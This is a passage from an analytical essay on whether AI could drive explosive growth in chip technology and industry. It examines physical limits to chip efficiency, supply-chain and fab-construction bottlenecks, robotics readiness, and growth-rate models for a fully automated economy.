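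In each of these cases people chose the task, and in most a program could score the answer. The strongest reason to expect much more is that circuit designers write code, which AI already does well. However, a software company can fix a faulty program overnight, while a chip designer who finds an error after manufacture may have to pay for new patterns and wait months for new chips. Checking a design is therefore a large part of the work, and AI that produces designs faster than anyone can check them would add little.

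### How much room is left?

High returns last only while chips can still be improved. Much of the past gain in today's kind of chip came from smaller transistors. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecasts that transistors will stop shrinking by the time their key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometres, or only a few atoms. According to Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end*, Moore's Law has already stalled by some measures and is approaching physical limits by others.

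Estimates of how much chips can still improve usually use calculations per joule of energy. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that the current type of chip could become 50 to 1,000 times as efficient. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses a central figure of about 200. Efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000, so a 200-fold gain would take about two decades at that pace.

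Automated research could use up this room for improvement quickly. A 200-fold gain is fewer than eight doublings. If returns stayed near 5, achieving it would take only about twice as much additional chip research as the world has done so far. With returns of 1.7, cumulative research would have to grow more than 20-fold, which is still conceivable with very many AI researchers. This calculation is rough, because returns would surely fall near the limit and the historical figure is per dollar, not per joule. Still, a successful chip-technology loop seems more likely to reach the limits of the current type of chip than to slow down because ideas are too hard to find.

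Beyond the current type of chip, the next barrier is Landauer's limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer. When a computer erases a bit, a memory cell that could have held either 0 or 1 ends in a single known state. The cell has become more orderly, and the laws of thermodynamics require at least as much extra disorder somewhere else, in the form of heat. The minimum energy per erased bit is:

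E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which links temperature to energy, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule is enough for about 3 × 10^20 erasures.

Forethought converts this into a limit for AI chips. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one loses 8 bits. Intermediate steps lose a few more, so Forethought rounds the total to 10. The limit is about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10^13, so the limit is about three million times higher, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

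Ten erasures per operation is optimistic. An 8-bit multiplier built from ordinary logic gates contains more than a hundred gates, and nearly all of them discard some information. Counting those losses would lower the estimate by about one order of magnitude, and moving data to and from memory also takes energy. Six orders of magnitude is better read as a distant upper limit than as an engineering target.

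A computer could in principle get past Landauer's limit through reversible computing, which avoids erasing information by keeping enough at each step to reconstruct the inputs. The blog post *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* casts doubt on this approach because error correction gets harder, designs get more complicated and perfect reversibility is impossible. The energy savings would also matter less on Earth than in space. The post also casts doubt on superconducting chips, which have larger components and need extreme cold, and on quantum computers, which it predicts will offer only small speed-ups on a few useful problems.

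The gap between two orders of magnitude and six is a problem for the idea of a separate chip-technology stage. The first two might come partly from existing factories and partly from new machines within them. The other four would need a successor to today's transistors, almost certainly with new materials and production lines. AI could do the research for such a successor, but an explosion that relied on it would have to wait for those lines to be built.

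### Access to wafers, experts and suppliers

A software company can automate its own research once its models are good enough. The chip-technology loop also needs the cooperation of several other companies. An AI designer needs TSMC's design rules, which specify what the factory can print reliably. To improve the manufacturing process itself, it would need the factory's measurements, including records of failed batches, and permission to run experiments on machines that could otherwise make chips for sale.

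*ChipNeMo* shows that a company can train AI on what its staff have written down, but the loop also depends on AI being able to acquire specialists' unwritten knowledge. Circuit design probably requires the least of this knowledge because it is done with code and simulators, while the most advanced manufacturing requires a great deal.

The loop also depends on a handful of suppliers keeping pace with one another. Forethought lists Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as important to the industry alongside the United States. If AI doubles the speed of a processor but memory makers can't speed up how their chips deliver data, many AI tasks won't run any faster. Even a chip that improves in every part still needs a share of the limited supply of wafers and packaging lines. Better research can increase the output from each wafer and line, but once a factory runs at full capacity, making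 many more chips requires another factory.

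## What would it take to automate the building of chips and factories?

A new chip factory depends on a long chain of physical work. Miners dig up quartz and metal ores, and chemical plants turn them into ultra-pure silicon, gases and light-sensitive coatings. Toolmakers supply the companies that build lithography and etching machines. Construction crews build the factory, power plants keep it running, and data centres house the finished chips. Automating the whole chain would require robots to do all this work and build more robots.

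Little of the human work in chipmaking takes place in the chip factory. McKinsey's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* puts equipment at about 35% of the lifetime cost of making chips, materials at 25%, and utilities and construction at 10 to 15% each, which leaves only 10 to 20% for maintenance and labour. Leading factories already move wafers between machines automatically, so replacing their remaining workers would not multiply output. Far more people work further up the supply chain, where ASML alone has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

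### More chips, or more of everything?

For some analysts, the last stage of an intelligence explosion involves only this chain. Forethought's chip-production loop is one example, and Cotra's "AI production" is another, though it also includes power plants. Others mean an expansion of all industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse use "industrial explosion" this way, as do Davidson and Hadshar (2025) in *The Industrial Explosion*. Binder (2026) gives the most detailed version of this broader view in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, using US government data on what 402 industries buy from one another.

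Automating the chip industry alone could increase chip production a great deal before the rest of industry had to be automated too. TSMC's revenue in 2025 was $122 billion, equal to about 0.1% of the world economy. If chip production grew tenfold, chipmakers could get the extra steel, concrete and copper by outbidding other customers. They couldn't get more lithography machines that way, because nobody else has any to spare.

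*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a technical post from 2026, describes how industries depend on one another. Making steel requires ore, coal and electricity, making machinery requires steel and electronics, and building factories requires concrete, steel and machinery. Eventually, once chipmakers use a large share of any of these inputs, chip production can grow only as fast as the industries that supply it.

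### Three phases of industrial growth

Davidson and Hadshar divide the broad version into phases, in what they call a rough research note.

In the first phase, AI directs human workers. People wear cameras and microphones, or perhaps just use their phones, and AI gives each of them advice as they work. It also uses the recordings to improve how whole factories operate, and coordinates large projects by adjusting the plan whenever something changes. This requires no progress in robotics, so it could begin as soon as AI is good enough at planning and explaining. How quickly it spread would depend on regulation and on whether workers accepted it. The gain is large but happens only once, because a more productive economy doesn't produce more workers.

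In the second phase, robots take over the physical work. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to happen gradually, with people keeping the tasks at which they have the greatest advantage. Many kinds of machines in many factories would make parts for one another, and together they could reproduce the whole set, though no single robot would copy itself. This would complete the feedback loop, since more robots could build more robots. Many of the early robots might be humanoid because existing equipment suits human bodies, but later ones could have other shapes.

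Ordinary industry would supply the first robots. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models investors who divert part of the economy's output into a fully automated sector, which at first buys goods from outside and reinvests everything it makes. The size of the initial investment affects when the automated sector dominates the economy, but not how fast it grows in the long run.

The third phase is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things from the atomic scale up. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, call it atomically precise manufacturing. The argument for it is that small things can be built faster. Bacteria copy themselves much faster than large animals do, and small objects have more surface area relative to their mass for taking in material. Bacteria are good evidence that tiny machines can reproduce quickly, but much weaker evidence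 that such machines could make a lithography system. This phase would need an invention that nobody has come close to making, whereas the second needs only better versions of existing machines.

### Would AI-directed workers produce ten times as much?

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first phase could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three factors and round down.

| Source of the gain | Davidson and Hadshar | A more cautious value |
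|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.5 |
| Better-run firms | 3 | 1.7 |
| More people in manual work | 2 | 1.5 |
| All three multiplied | 12, rounded to 10 | about 4 |

The first factor comes from differences between workers in the same firm. In two studies of mostly manual jobs, a worker three standard deviations above the mean, roughly the best in a thousand, produced 1.6 or 1.9 times as much as the average. For the full doubling, AI advice would have to make average workers at least that good. Advice can replace experience and planning, but not strength or years of practice with a tool. On an assembly line, the slowest station also limits the output of the whole line. Given these limits, even a factor of 1.5 is a generous estimate.

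For the second factor, Davidson and Hadshar look at firms whose productivity is two standard deviations above the mean. Depending on the study, these firms are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. Davidson and Hadshar don't use firms further above the mean because AI without advanced robots could do little to improve the quality of a firm's equipment.

The low end of that range seems the better guide. In *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), the economist Chad Syverson reported that an American factory near the top of its industry makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. This implies that a factory two standard deviations above average is about 1.7 times as productive as an average one. Larger gaps between firms partly reflect better machines, which AI advice would not supply. Good firms also tend to employ good workers, so multiplying the first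 two factors counts some of the gain twice. A direct experiment found a much smaller effect. When Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave Indian textile mills months of free management consulting, productivity rose by 17% in the first year. However, AI could advise every firm all the time, and might give better advice than the consultants did.

The third factor depends on people who lose office jobs to AI taking up manual work. Rich countries have enough of them to double the manual workforce, and Binder also expects people to move into factories in large numbers during an automation boom, because rising prices for physical goods would raise factory wages. But doubling the workforce without adding machines would raise output only about 1.5-fold, if labour has a weight of 0.6 in production, a common assumption. Factories that now close at night could do better by adding shifts.

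A fourfold rise in physical output would still be enormous, but it wouldn't carry over to chips. The best chip factories already run day and night, and TSMC already leads its industry, so it has no better firm to catch up with. AI-directed workers would help chip production more by speeding up construction and the assembly of equipment.

### Why industry would lag behind software

Davidson and Hadshar expect industrial growth to start after the intelligence explosion, for much the same reasons that Forethought puts robots last in its order of loops. They also expect it to be slower at first, for two reasons.

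One argument is that robots have been improving more slowly than AI. By their figures, the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, and the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. For robots, they guess a doubling time of one to four years. The range is wide because Goldman Sachs had forecast that robot costs would fall by 15 to 20% a year, then found they had recently fallen by 40%. At the faster rate, robots have been improving more quickly than chips, so this argument distinguishes industry from software but not clearly from chip technology.

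The other reason is more convincing. A company that has trained a powerful model can run millions of copies at once, but a company that perfected a humanoid robot would need years to make its first million. Cleverer designers would do little to shorten this delay, and chipmakers already face a similar one.

### How fast can chipmakers build?

In 2026 TSMC had strong reasons to build quickly, since demand exceeded supply and the company was very profitable. It planned to spend $60 to 64 billion on new capacity that year, about 50% more than in 2025. TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reports that five factories for TSMC's newest manufacturing process were due to begin raising output in 2026, the most aggressive expansion in the company's history. By October TSMC had nearly 25 projects under construction worldwide, according to Zhang's *台积电法说会* (2026), a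 Chinese-language report on the company's earnings call.

TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told analysts that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, with "no shortcuts". SemiWiki read this as advice to Elon Musk, who plans a chip factory called Terafab. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026) gives the same building time and forecasts that supply will stay tight for about three years.

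Judging by other figures, the building itself can go up faster. Among 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, the average time from groundbreaking to production was 682 days, or about 22 months, according to data from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported by TrendForce. The average was 584 days in Japan, 654 in Taiwan and 736 in the United States. The builder Exyte finds a much larger gap in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*: a factory takes 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, where permits take longer and crews don't work around the clock. Exyte's total includes design and permits, which CSET's leaves out.

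Some of the delay therefore comes from rules and working hours, and a government could remove it. CSET's *No Permits No Fabs* recommends more regulatory support for this reason. But equipping a finished building would still take time. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said in January that construction of the company's second Arizona factory was complete. Volume production is due to start in the third quarter of 2027, about a year and a half later, because TSMC first has to install the machines and get them working. Using robots to construct the building faster would not shorten that period.

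The machines are scarce. ASML (2026) expected to be able to make about 65 of its standard extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines in 2026. It planned to make 30% more in 2027 and was looking into another 30% increase for 2028, which would bring annual output to about 110. At that rate, production would double every two years and eight months. Gore-Langton's *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026) reports that by October the company had conceded that even this would not fully meet demand. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI demand* (2026) adds that the shortfall covers both 2027 and 2028. ASML made a profit of €5 billion in that quarter, so it isn't short of money to expand.

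AI chip production is nevertheless growing faster than the supply of these machines. TSMC, which makes most of the leading AI chips, forecast in January that its revenue from them would grow by 55 to 60% a year between 2024 and 2029, or roughly tenfold in total. Wei later said the forecast may be conservative, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026). Revenue is an imperfect measure of production because it also rises with prices.

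Part of the growth can come from existing capacity. AI chips brought in less than a fifth of TSMC's revenue in 2025, so AI companies can still take production from phones and other products. TSMC is also converting older lines to newer processes. If revenue roughly tracks capacity, these changes could raise AI chip output perhaps fivefold. After that, growth would depend on new factories and machines, or on getting more out of each wafer.

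New factories are also becoming more expensive. TSMC says the same capacity costs substantially more for its newest process than for the previous one, and will cost even more for a later one. A 50% increase in spending therefore buys less than 50% more capacity.

### The wait for electricity

Finished chips need power to run. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that power projects completed in the United States in 2023 had typically taken nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation, compared with less than two years for those completed in 2008. The International Energy Agency, in *Energy and AI* (2025), estimated that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies. It also found that waits for transformers and cables had doubled in three years.

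A determined company can get round some of this. Musk's xAI powered its first large data centre in Memphis partly with mobile gas turbines. Such measures help individual sites, but if data centres keep multiplying, manufacturers will still need to build far more generating equipment.

In Binder's model of an automation boom, electricity generation takes about four years to double for the first time even with unlimited robot labour, because the industry is already large and new plants need a lot of capital. The next doubling takes two years. The narrow version of the industrial stage may therefore run short of power while chips are still a small part of the economy.

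### Robots in use today

The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024. Companies installed roughly 540,000 that year, about as many as the year before. Most industrial robots are arms that repeat programmed movements, for example to weld a car body. Davidson and Hadshar note that the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, so there was no sign of explosive growth in these figures.

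Humanoid robots are far rarer. Davidson and Hadshar added up the available counts in 2025 and got a total of fewer than 100,000 ever made. Most were companions or demonstration models, such as SoftBank's wheeled Pepper. A much smaller number could do useful factory work.

Prices are less of an obstacle. According to Binder, the Chinese manufacturer Unitree charges around $13,500 for a child-sized humanoid, and Tesla's reported target for the full-size Optimus is $20,000. Davidson and Hadshar put the cost of making a commercial humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000. Binder points out that the parts resemble those of a car, which suggests a price in the tens of thousands of dollars if humanoids were made in similar numbers.

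Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. That assumes the robot is as good as a person and costs nothing to run. But a $100,000 robot that works at half human speed and is out of use half the time would still pay for itself in about a year and a half, before running costs, and many factory owners would accept that. So a robot can be slow and fairly expensive and still be worth buying, as long as it can do the job without a person standing by to step in when it fails.

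### Is control the only thing missing?

Binder argues that robot hardware is nearly good enough to build chips and factories. Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but because they couldn't see or think, engineers had to program every movement at great cost. People have also controlled machines to do skilled work since the late 1940s, first to handle radioactive material and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery, so the machines were good enough when a competent person controlled them.

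Binder's best example is the split-hook prosthesis, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. Amputees use it to farm and weld. Factories could make the work even easier for robots by mounting tools directly on their arms, so the robots wouldn't need to grip a handle or pull a trigger.

The argument also depends on AI being able to control machines competently. Binder assumes an AI that can do every job a person can do remotely, and reasons that it must already have mastered real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction. Current systems offer some support for this. Language models can direct robot arms and fly drones, and robots trained on recordings of people operating them remotely can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with simple grippers.

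Two roboticists, Rodney Brooks and Ken Goldberg, are among the strongest critics of this optimism. Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that companies are trying to teach robots from videos of people, which leave out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. Brooks describes an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to pick up and light a match.

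The match experiment supports both sides. Touch clearly matters, but the person with numb fingers still lit the match, and a cheap robot that works day and night can be worth buying even if it is four times as slow as a human. But that person, like the amputee with a hook, had a lifetime of experience with objects. Goldberg discusses whether AI can get that experience some other way.

Goldberg, of the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that the text used to train large language models would take a person about 100,000 years to read. Robots have no comparable body of data to learn from. Goldberg suggests using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, then letting them collect data as they work. Collecting 100,000 years of experience would take 10,000 robots ten years of continuous work, or a million robots about five weeks. But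 nobody will buy a million robots until they work fairly well. Simulation or better learning methods could reduce how much experience robots need, and an intelligence explosion in software would presumably supply such methods if they exist.

Reliability is a separate problem, and perhaps the hardest. If a job has 100 steps and a robot succeeds at each 99% of the time, it finishes the whole job without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. Some mistakes are easy to fix, such as dropping a cardboard box, but dropping a mirror from a lithography machine could hold up a factory. Self-driving cars also took a long time to become reliable. They completed a test course of mock city streets in 2007, but Waymo didn't open a driverless taxi service to the public until 2020.

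Binder is right that existing hardware could do much more than it does, and robots are cheap enough that even clumsy ones would find buyers. But the conclusion that robots would soon be able to do everything depends on starting with AI that can already do every remote job. An intelligence explosion could begin with AI that is excellent at software research but much worse at predicting how a cable bends. In that case, robots would probably spread first through work where mistakes do little harm, such as moving materials, and only later into the precise assembly and repair that chip production depends on.

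Economists raise a related objection that would apply even if robots were excellent at most tasks. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of "weak links", the tasks that hold back all the others. Jones and Tonetti estimate in a very preliminary paper that acceleration from automation would make output only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060. Their estimate depends on an automation rate they got by asking ChatGPT, and it covers the whole economy, including services that an industrial explosion could do without.

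Binder replies that workers can move to whatever robots can't do. If people are still needed for one task in twenty, production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of workers. This works if workers are interchangeable. An office worker can learn to pour concrete in weeks, but the people who align the optics of a lithography machine have trained for years, and there are few of them. For chip production, Binder's twentyfold figure holds only if AI can teach such skills quickly or learn them itself.

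## How fast could a fully automated industry double in size?

Imagine an economy whose only product is a machine that builds copies of itself. Every 100 machines build 67 new ones a year, and 7 of those replace worn-out machines, which leaves 60 extra. New machines start work at once, so the stock grows at a continuous rate of 0.6 a year and doubles in about 1.2 years (0.69 divided by the growth rate). If the owners trade half of the extra machines for things to consume, the growth rate drops to 0.3 and doubling takes about 2.3 years.

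Real factories can't grow like this because they need workers, and factories don't make workers. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first part of a 2026 series, Damon Binder estimates how fast American industry could reproduce itself if robots and AI eventually removed this limit but technology otherwise stayed as it is. He estimates that output could double roughly every year, which is close to the rate in the imaginary economy.

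### From one machine to 398 industries

The estimate uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The most recent detailed American tables cover 2017.

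For each of 398 industries, the calculation needs three kinds of numbers:

- the inputs it uses up per dollar of output, such as the electricity that goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium
- the buildings and equipment it needs per dollar of annual output
- how fast they wear out, typically 10 to 20% a year for equipment and 2 to 4% for buildings

If people consume nothing, the output of each good has to equal the sum of its uses:

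output = inputs used up + replacements for worn-out capital + growth rate × capital in use

The imaginary economy shows how this works once there is a supply chain. Suppose the machines are made of steel. Building one machine a year takes one machine in a workshop and half a machine in a steel mill, so the economy needs 1.5 machines for each machine it makes per year. A hundred machines therefore make 67, and subtracting the 7 that wear out gives 0.6 again. This works only if two thirds of the machines are in workshops and one third in mills. With any other split, one of the two industries holds the other back.

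With 398 industries, a computer has to find the mix that grows fastest. The fastest rate at which they can all grow together, with everything reinvested, is called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it. The mix is very different from today's economy, with machinery rising from 1% of American output to 17% and construction from 5% to 20%.

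If labour were free and factories kept their present hours, the rate would be 0.61 a year. But many factories stand idle at night and at weekends. The US Census Bureau asks manufacturers how much they could produce in an emergency, running around the clock with normal stops for maintenance. At that level of output, the rate would be 0.85 a year.

Binder also ran a coarser version of the calculation for 18 rich countries. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data look faulty, the rates at present hours range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54. The result therefore doesn't depend on anything peculiar to American industry.

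### Robots, mines, delays and consumption

Labour wouldn't be free, because the robots and computers that supply it have to be built. Binder adds this cost and three other corrections one at a time, so each row of the table also includes the corrections from the rows above it.

| | Growth rate, emergency use | Doubling time, emergency use | Doubling time, present hours | Doubling time, no stops at all |
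|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months | 14 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months | 15 months | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months | 16 months | 7 months |
| Construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months | 18 months | 9 months |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 26 months | 36 months | 15 months |

Robots and computing make little difference to the growth rate because Binder expects them to be cheap. A $30,000 robot body that works day and night replaces about four workers, and a $425,000 share of a data centre replaces about 130. If both cost ten times as much, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 and doubling takes 18 months. Binder later wrote that a tenfold increase would not significantly affect growth, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. A tenfold increase isn't an extreme case, since the plausible range for the computing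 power that matches a human brain spans four orders of magnitude.

Mining gets more expensive as miners use up the best deposits, and copper is the most important case. Ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today, so miners have to dig up and crush four times as much rock for each tonne of copper. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and equipment would take about as much copper as people have mined so far. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that after that doubling, each tonne would need 1.4 times as much mining equipment as now, and 3.3 times as much in an economy ten times the present size. But mining is a small industry, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, so minerals alone would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Most of the drop from 0.79 to 0.70 comes from oil and gas.

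Delays matter because a half-built factory ties up materials that could be producing something elsewhere. Binder assumes that equipment sits idle for an average of one month before use, and building materials for an average of six. Since builders use materials gradually, a six-month average corresponds to about a year of construction. Chip factories take nearly twice as long to build, and then years to reach full output.

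*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* gives a simple formula for the effect of delays. If a is the growth rate without delays and T is the delay in years, the actual growth rate g satisfies:

g = a × e^(−g × T)

With a half-year delay, the imaginary economy grows at a rate of 0.47 per year instead of 0.6, so it doubles in 18 months instead of 14. If its machines were ten times as productive, it would double in 1.4 months without the delay and 4 months with it. The faster an economy grows, the more its growth rate depends on how long things take to build rather than how productive they are once built.

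Consumption has the largest effect and is the hardest to predict. The 0.32 comes from a standard formula for how people divide income between the present and the future, and Binder offers it only as an illustration. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest far more when returns are so high, because those that don't will fall behind. If two countries start equal and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will have about twice as much industry after two years. This competition might well keep investment high, but voters and shareholders would also want some of the money.

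### Growing without fossil fuels

*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the world has already extracted about half of its recoverable oil, and that building an economy four times the present size would use up most of the rest. Gas could support growth to perhaps eight or ten times the present size, and coal would last much longer, but burning them on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

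Binder therefore also calculates growth for an economy that runs entirely on electricity, at the prices expected for 2030. Before delays and consumption, the rate is 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, compared with 0.79 for today's mix of fuels. The table's rate of 0.70 is supposed to account for the switch to renewable energy, but these figures suggest that it includes only a small part of the resulting slowdown. If delays and consumption slow growth in the same proportion as in the table, an electrified economy doubles every three to three and a half years rather than every 26 months. The solar figure is probably too high, because four hours of storage won't last a night.

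Even doubling every three years would be far faster than the American economy, which has recently taken two or three decades to double. But the headline figure of one year is for an economy that burns fossil fuels and puts none of its output toward consumption.

### Starting from today's factories

The von Neumann rate also assumes that the economy already has the right mix of industries, which it does not. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* calculates the fastest way to reach that mix without letting anyone's consumption fall. Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Electricity takes longest among the industries that matter most for growth, and Binder treats it as the best measure of the economy's overall size because everything needs it.

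Electricity doubles after 4.3 years, and again 2.3 years later, if factories run around the clock, half of output goes into investment and new capital takes half a year to come into use. With a one-year delay and 30% of output invested, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Investing more than about 70% doesn't help, because the machinery makers can't expand any faster. Tearing down existing buildings and equipment for parts saves a few months at most. Much of today's capital is housing, which people are living in and which can't be used to build factories.

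In the post's simpler model, investors fund a fully automated sector. Total output doubles after about five years if they invest 13% of the economy's output every year, and after about twelve years if they invest 0.1%. Exponential growth makes up for starting small, so a few determined companies could begin the process on their own.

All of these times start when robots can do every job, which is later than when the first useful robots go on sale. They also assume the best possible plan, whereas real investors would build too many of some factories and too few of others. However, companies would probably have expanded their machinery and power plants before full automation, which would shorten the transition.

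### Other production methods

Robots don't need offices, canteens or drivers' cabs. Removing everything factories have only because people work there raises the growth rate to 0.88 even with delays, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, though that figure leaves out the costlier mining and energy. The post also considers bringing every factory up to the standard of the better ones and making equipment cheaper but less durable. If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold over a machine's 30-year life, so nearly all the work the machine does in its later years is negligible compared with what newer machines do.

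The most surprising source of growth is old technology. Since 1947, American manufacturers have mostly replaced workers with more and better machines, which saves labour but requires more capital for each unit of output. The von Neumann rate falls as that capital requirement rises, so it has more than halved over the period. If robot labour is nearly free, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and few machines can be a better investment than a 2017 mill with five workers and many machines. Binder estimates that all these changes together could raise the growth rate to 1 to 2 per year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

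However, much of this gain depends on fossil fuels. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* compares two ways of powering an economy without the offices and canteens. The growth rate before delays is 1.15 per year with today's fuels and 0.48 with today's solar panels, which means doubling takes 17 months with solar. Better-run factories would help little while the panels remain so slow to make.

Growth is limited by the energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to produce the energy that went into making it. For solar panels in Binder's tables, this is about 1.6 years. If panels supply all the energy and all of it goes into making more panels, the energy supply can grow at a continuous rate of at most 1/1.6, or about 0.63, a year. It therefore can't double in less than 13 months, even if nothing else limits growth.

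Part 4 estimates how short the payback time could become with decades of engineering. Its solar panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots roll out and staple to the ground, and it lasts one year instead of 25. Batteries made mostly of iron ore store power for the night, and aluminium lines carry it 1,000 kilometres. The whole system has an energy payback time of about ten days. After including the factories that make it and the time needed to build them, Binder finds that the energy supply could double in as little as 16 days with this design, or in 9 to 23 days with other distances and storage arrangements.

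This calculation shows that energy wouldn't prevent an economy from doubling in weeks, provided the design works. Nobody has built it, and engineers have tested one of the battery materials for only a few hundred hours. Known reserves of iodine and caesium, which the panels need, would run out at five or six times the world's present power use, although a different design could avoid caesium, and seawater contains more iodine. Binder also acknowledges that robots and chips have longer supply chains than panels and might grow more slowly, but doesn't estimate by how much.

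### How fast could robots build robots?

Davidson and Hadshar reached a similar figure in 2025 with much simpler arithmetic. They use two methods to estimate that the number of robots in the world could initially double in about a year, given today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control them.

The first estimate compares the value factories produce each year with the value of their physical capital. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so at that rate they would take about two years to reproduce the capital. Part of the value currently pays for human labour, which lengthens the estimate, but automated factories could also run at night, and Davidson and Hadshar expect that gain to outweigh the cost of labour. They then allow for AI making factories two to four times as productive, which brings the doubling time down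 to a year or less.

The other method starts with a robot that costs $100,000. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. The robot works three times as many hours and, with AI directing it, twice as productively, so it produces $240,000 of value a year and pays for itself in five months. But a growing robot industry would eventually have to build its own factories, and building one in weeks would be extremely expensive, if possible at all. Allowing for this raises the doubling time from five months to one or two years. Cheap AI labour in robot design and management might then halve it.

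The agreement with Binder's series is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method, which is essentially a one-industry version of the same calculation. That method also leaves out the mines, power plants and railways that factories depend on. The second method is more independent, but Davidson and Hadshar trust it less. They conclude that the likely doubling time is a few years, rather than months or decades, which is about as precise as the evidence allows. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled about every two years when demand for them was strong.

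### Would each doubling be faster than the last?

With fixed technology, the number of robots doubles at a steady pace. Davidson and Hadshar expect the pace to quicken because of Wright's law, the observation that the cost of a product tends to fall by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative output doubles. If robots become half as expensive to make, the same number of robots can make twice as many new ones, and the growth rate doubles.

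No good data exist on how quickly robot costs fall as output grows, so Davidson and Hadshar look at how many doublings of output it took to halve costs elsewhere. It took 1 to 2.5 doublings in hardware industries, 2 to 10 in energy and about 3 in the economy as a whole. They estimate 1 to 5 doublings for robots.

With the central value of 3 and a first doubling that takes one year, the second takes about 9.5 months, the fourth 6 months and the tenth 1.5 months. The first ten doublings take 4.4 years in total, and infinitely many would take 4.8. Simple models of chip and software research produce the same kind of mathematical end date, and this one is just as unrealistic, because Wright's law doesn't account for the time it takes to build a factory. With the delay formula above, growth would keep speeding up, but much more gradually.

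Davidson and Hadshar extend the calculation to the largest number of robots the Earth could support. If robots were as efficient as human bodies, which use about 100 watts, 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion of them. Starting from about 100,000 humanoids today, reaching that number would take 30 doublings, after which the doubling time would be a few hours. If each halving of cost took 5 doublings, it would be a few days, and if it took 1, less than a second. This last result shows that the law should not be extrapolated this far.

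Counting from the first 100,000 humanoids also exaggerates how much learning remains. Making more robots requires steel, electricity and machine tools, and those industries are already large. The world now uses about 18 terawatts of power, and 5% of sunlight is about 550 times as much, which allows only nine doublings at today's efficiency. If the machinery that makes robots follows Wright's law from its present size, those nine doublings cut the doubling time from a year to about six weeks when cost halves every 3 doublings, but only to three and a half months when it halves every 5.

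In most of the historical data behind the law, output rose steadily over decades, so it is hard to tell whether costs fell because companies produced more or because engineers had more time. If time was the reason, ten doublings in four years would reduce costs much less. AI could make up for this by doing decades of engineering in those four years, but the savings would then come from research rather than production.

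Davidson and Hadshar support their fast end point with an argument from biology. Fruit flies, which unlike bacteria have brains, can double their population in days under ideal conditions, and rats can in about six weeks. Physical things that move, sense and process information can therefore reproduce that quickly, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as a rough limit for robots.

Animals prove that fast reproduction is possible. But a fly starts with rotting fruit, which already contains most of the molecules it needs, while a robot industry has to start with rock. Flies also don't build their own energy supply. Algae do, and the fastest double every couple of hours, but Part 4 of Binder's series points out that they can't generate electricity or send energy over long distances. None of these organisms makes anything like a computer chip. Biology is therefore better evidence that no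 law of nature forbids doubling in weeks than that any particular path would get today's factories to that speed.

### Why automated production differs from automated research

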